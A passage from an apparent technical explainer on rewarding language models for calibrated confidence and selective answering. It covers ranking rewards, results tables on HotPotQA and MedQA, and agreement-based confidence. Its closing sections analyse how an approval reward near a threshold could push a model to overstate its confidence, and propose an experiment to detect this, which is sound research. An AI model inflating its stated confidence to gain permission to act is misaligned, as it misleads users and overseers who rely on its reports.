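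Part of that gap comes from using the 91% threshold without checking it on held-out problems. With a threshold of 83%, the confidence model was right on 80.9% of problems and wrong on 5.8%. Even with a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer, it would have scored 0.23 per problem instead of 0.17. The specially trained copy scored 0.35, so the lower threshold would have closed about a third of the gap.

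### Rewarding a good ranking

A developer can directly reward a model for separating right answers from wrong ones. *SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026) builds selective prediction into fine-tuning and reports a better balance between coverage and accuracy than standard baselines on general, commonsense and medical questions.

Luo and colleagues base their reward on the area under the risk-coverage curve. During training, they pool N answers and sort them from least to most confident. The answer in position i gets the weight

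w = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − i + 1),

and the reward is +w if it is right and −w if it is wrong. With eight answers, the weights run from 0.125 for the least confident to 2.72 for the most confident. At p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6w − 0.4w = 0.2w, which is 0.025 in the lowest position and 0.54 in the highest.

A model therefore gains by reporting the highest confidence it can whenever its chance of being right, p, is above 0.5, even if p is only 0.6. When p is below 0.5, it gains by reporting the lowest confidence it can. So training can favour high reports even when no threshold depends on them. The whole batch would score best if the reports ranked the answers in order of p, but the reward for each answer separately favours extreme reports.

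Luo and colleagues compared this reward with the others on HotPotQA and on six question sets the model hadn't been trained on. A lower area is better.

| Training reward | Calibration error (points) | Area under the risk-coverage curve | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Area on the six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57 | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| Right or wrong | 56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
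| Correctness plus Brier | 5 | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| Ranking | 24 | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.41 |

The ranking reward gave the best area on both the familiar and the new questions, and did so again with Llama 3.1 8B. The improvement on new questions is less secure than it looks in the table, because it depended on the training setup. With fewer questions in each training batch, the area on the six sets of new questions rose to 0.47 or 0.48, no better than with the other rewards.

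An untrained measure of confidence also did well. Luo and colleagues took the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, sampled eight responses to each question and used the agreement between them as its confidence. This gave an area of 0.37 on HotPotQA, better than the 0.44 that the ranking reward achieved with stated confidence, but it took eight times as much computation. Combining agreement with the ranking reward lowered the area only slightly further, to 0.35.

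They also tested the HotPotQA models on MedQA, choosing thresholds on one set of questions to reach 75% accuracy on another. The model trained with the ranking reward reached 78.9%, but it answered only 38 of the 1,273 questions (3.0%) and got 30 right. The model trained with the correctness-plus-Brier reward reached 72.2%, answering 18 questions (1.4%) and getting 13 right. If one more of those 18 answers had been right, it would have passed the target too.

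### Training with a reward for being allowed to act

None of these experiments gave the model a separate reward for getting permission to act. Under the three-way reward, the model decides for itself whether to answer and is penalized for errors. In *Rewarding Doubt* and *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the stated confidence affects only the score for accuracy. Wu and colleagues come closest, because in their derivation the stated confidence determines whether the answer counts. But a model that clears the threshold still gains only if its answer is right, and loses if it is wrong.

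These remedies are therefore untested against an approval prize. In theory, the correctness-plus-Brier reward would fail as described earlier. With a threshold of 75%, a model with p = 0.6 would lose only 0.0225 by reporting 75%, so any larger prize would reward the exaggeration, though the model would still choose its answer honestly.

A developer could test whether models learn to overstate their confidence near a threshold by training several copies of a model with the correctness-plus-Brier reward and giving some of them a small extra reward when their reported confidence reaches the threshold. If those copies learned the incentive, their reports would cluster at the threshold, unlike those of the other copies.
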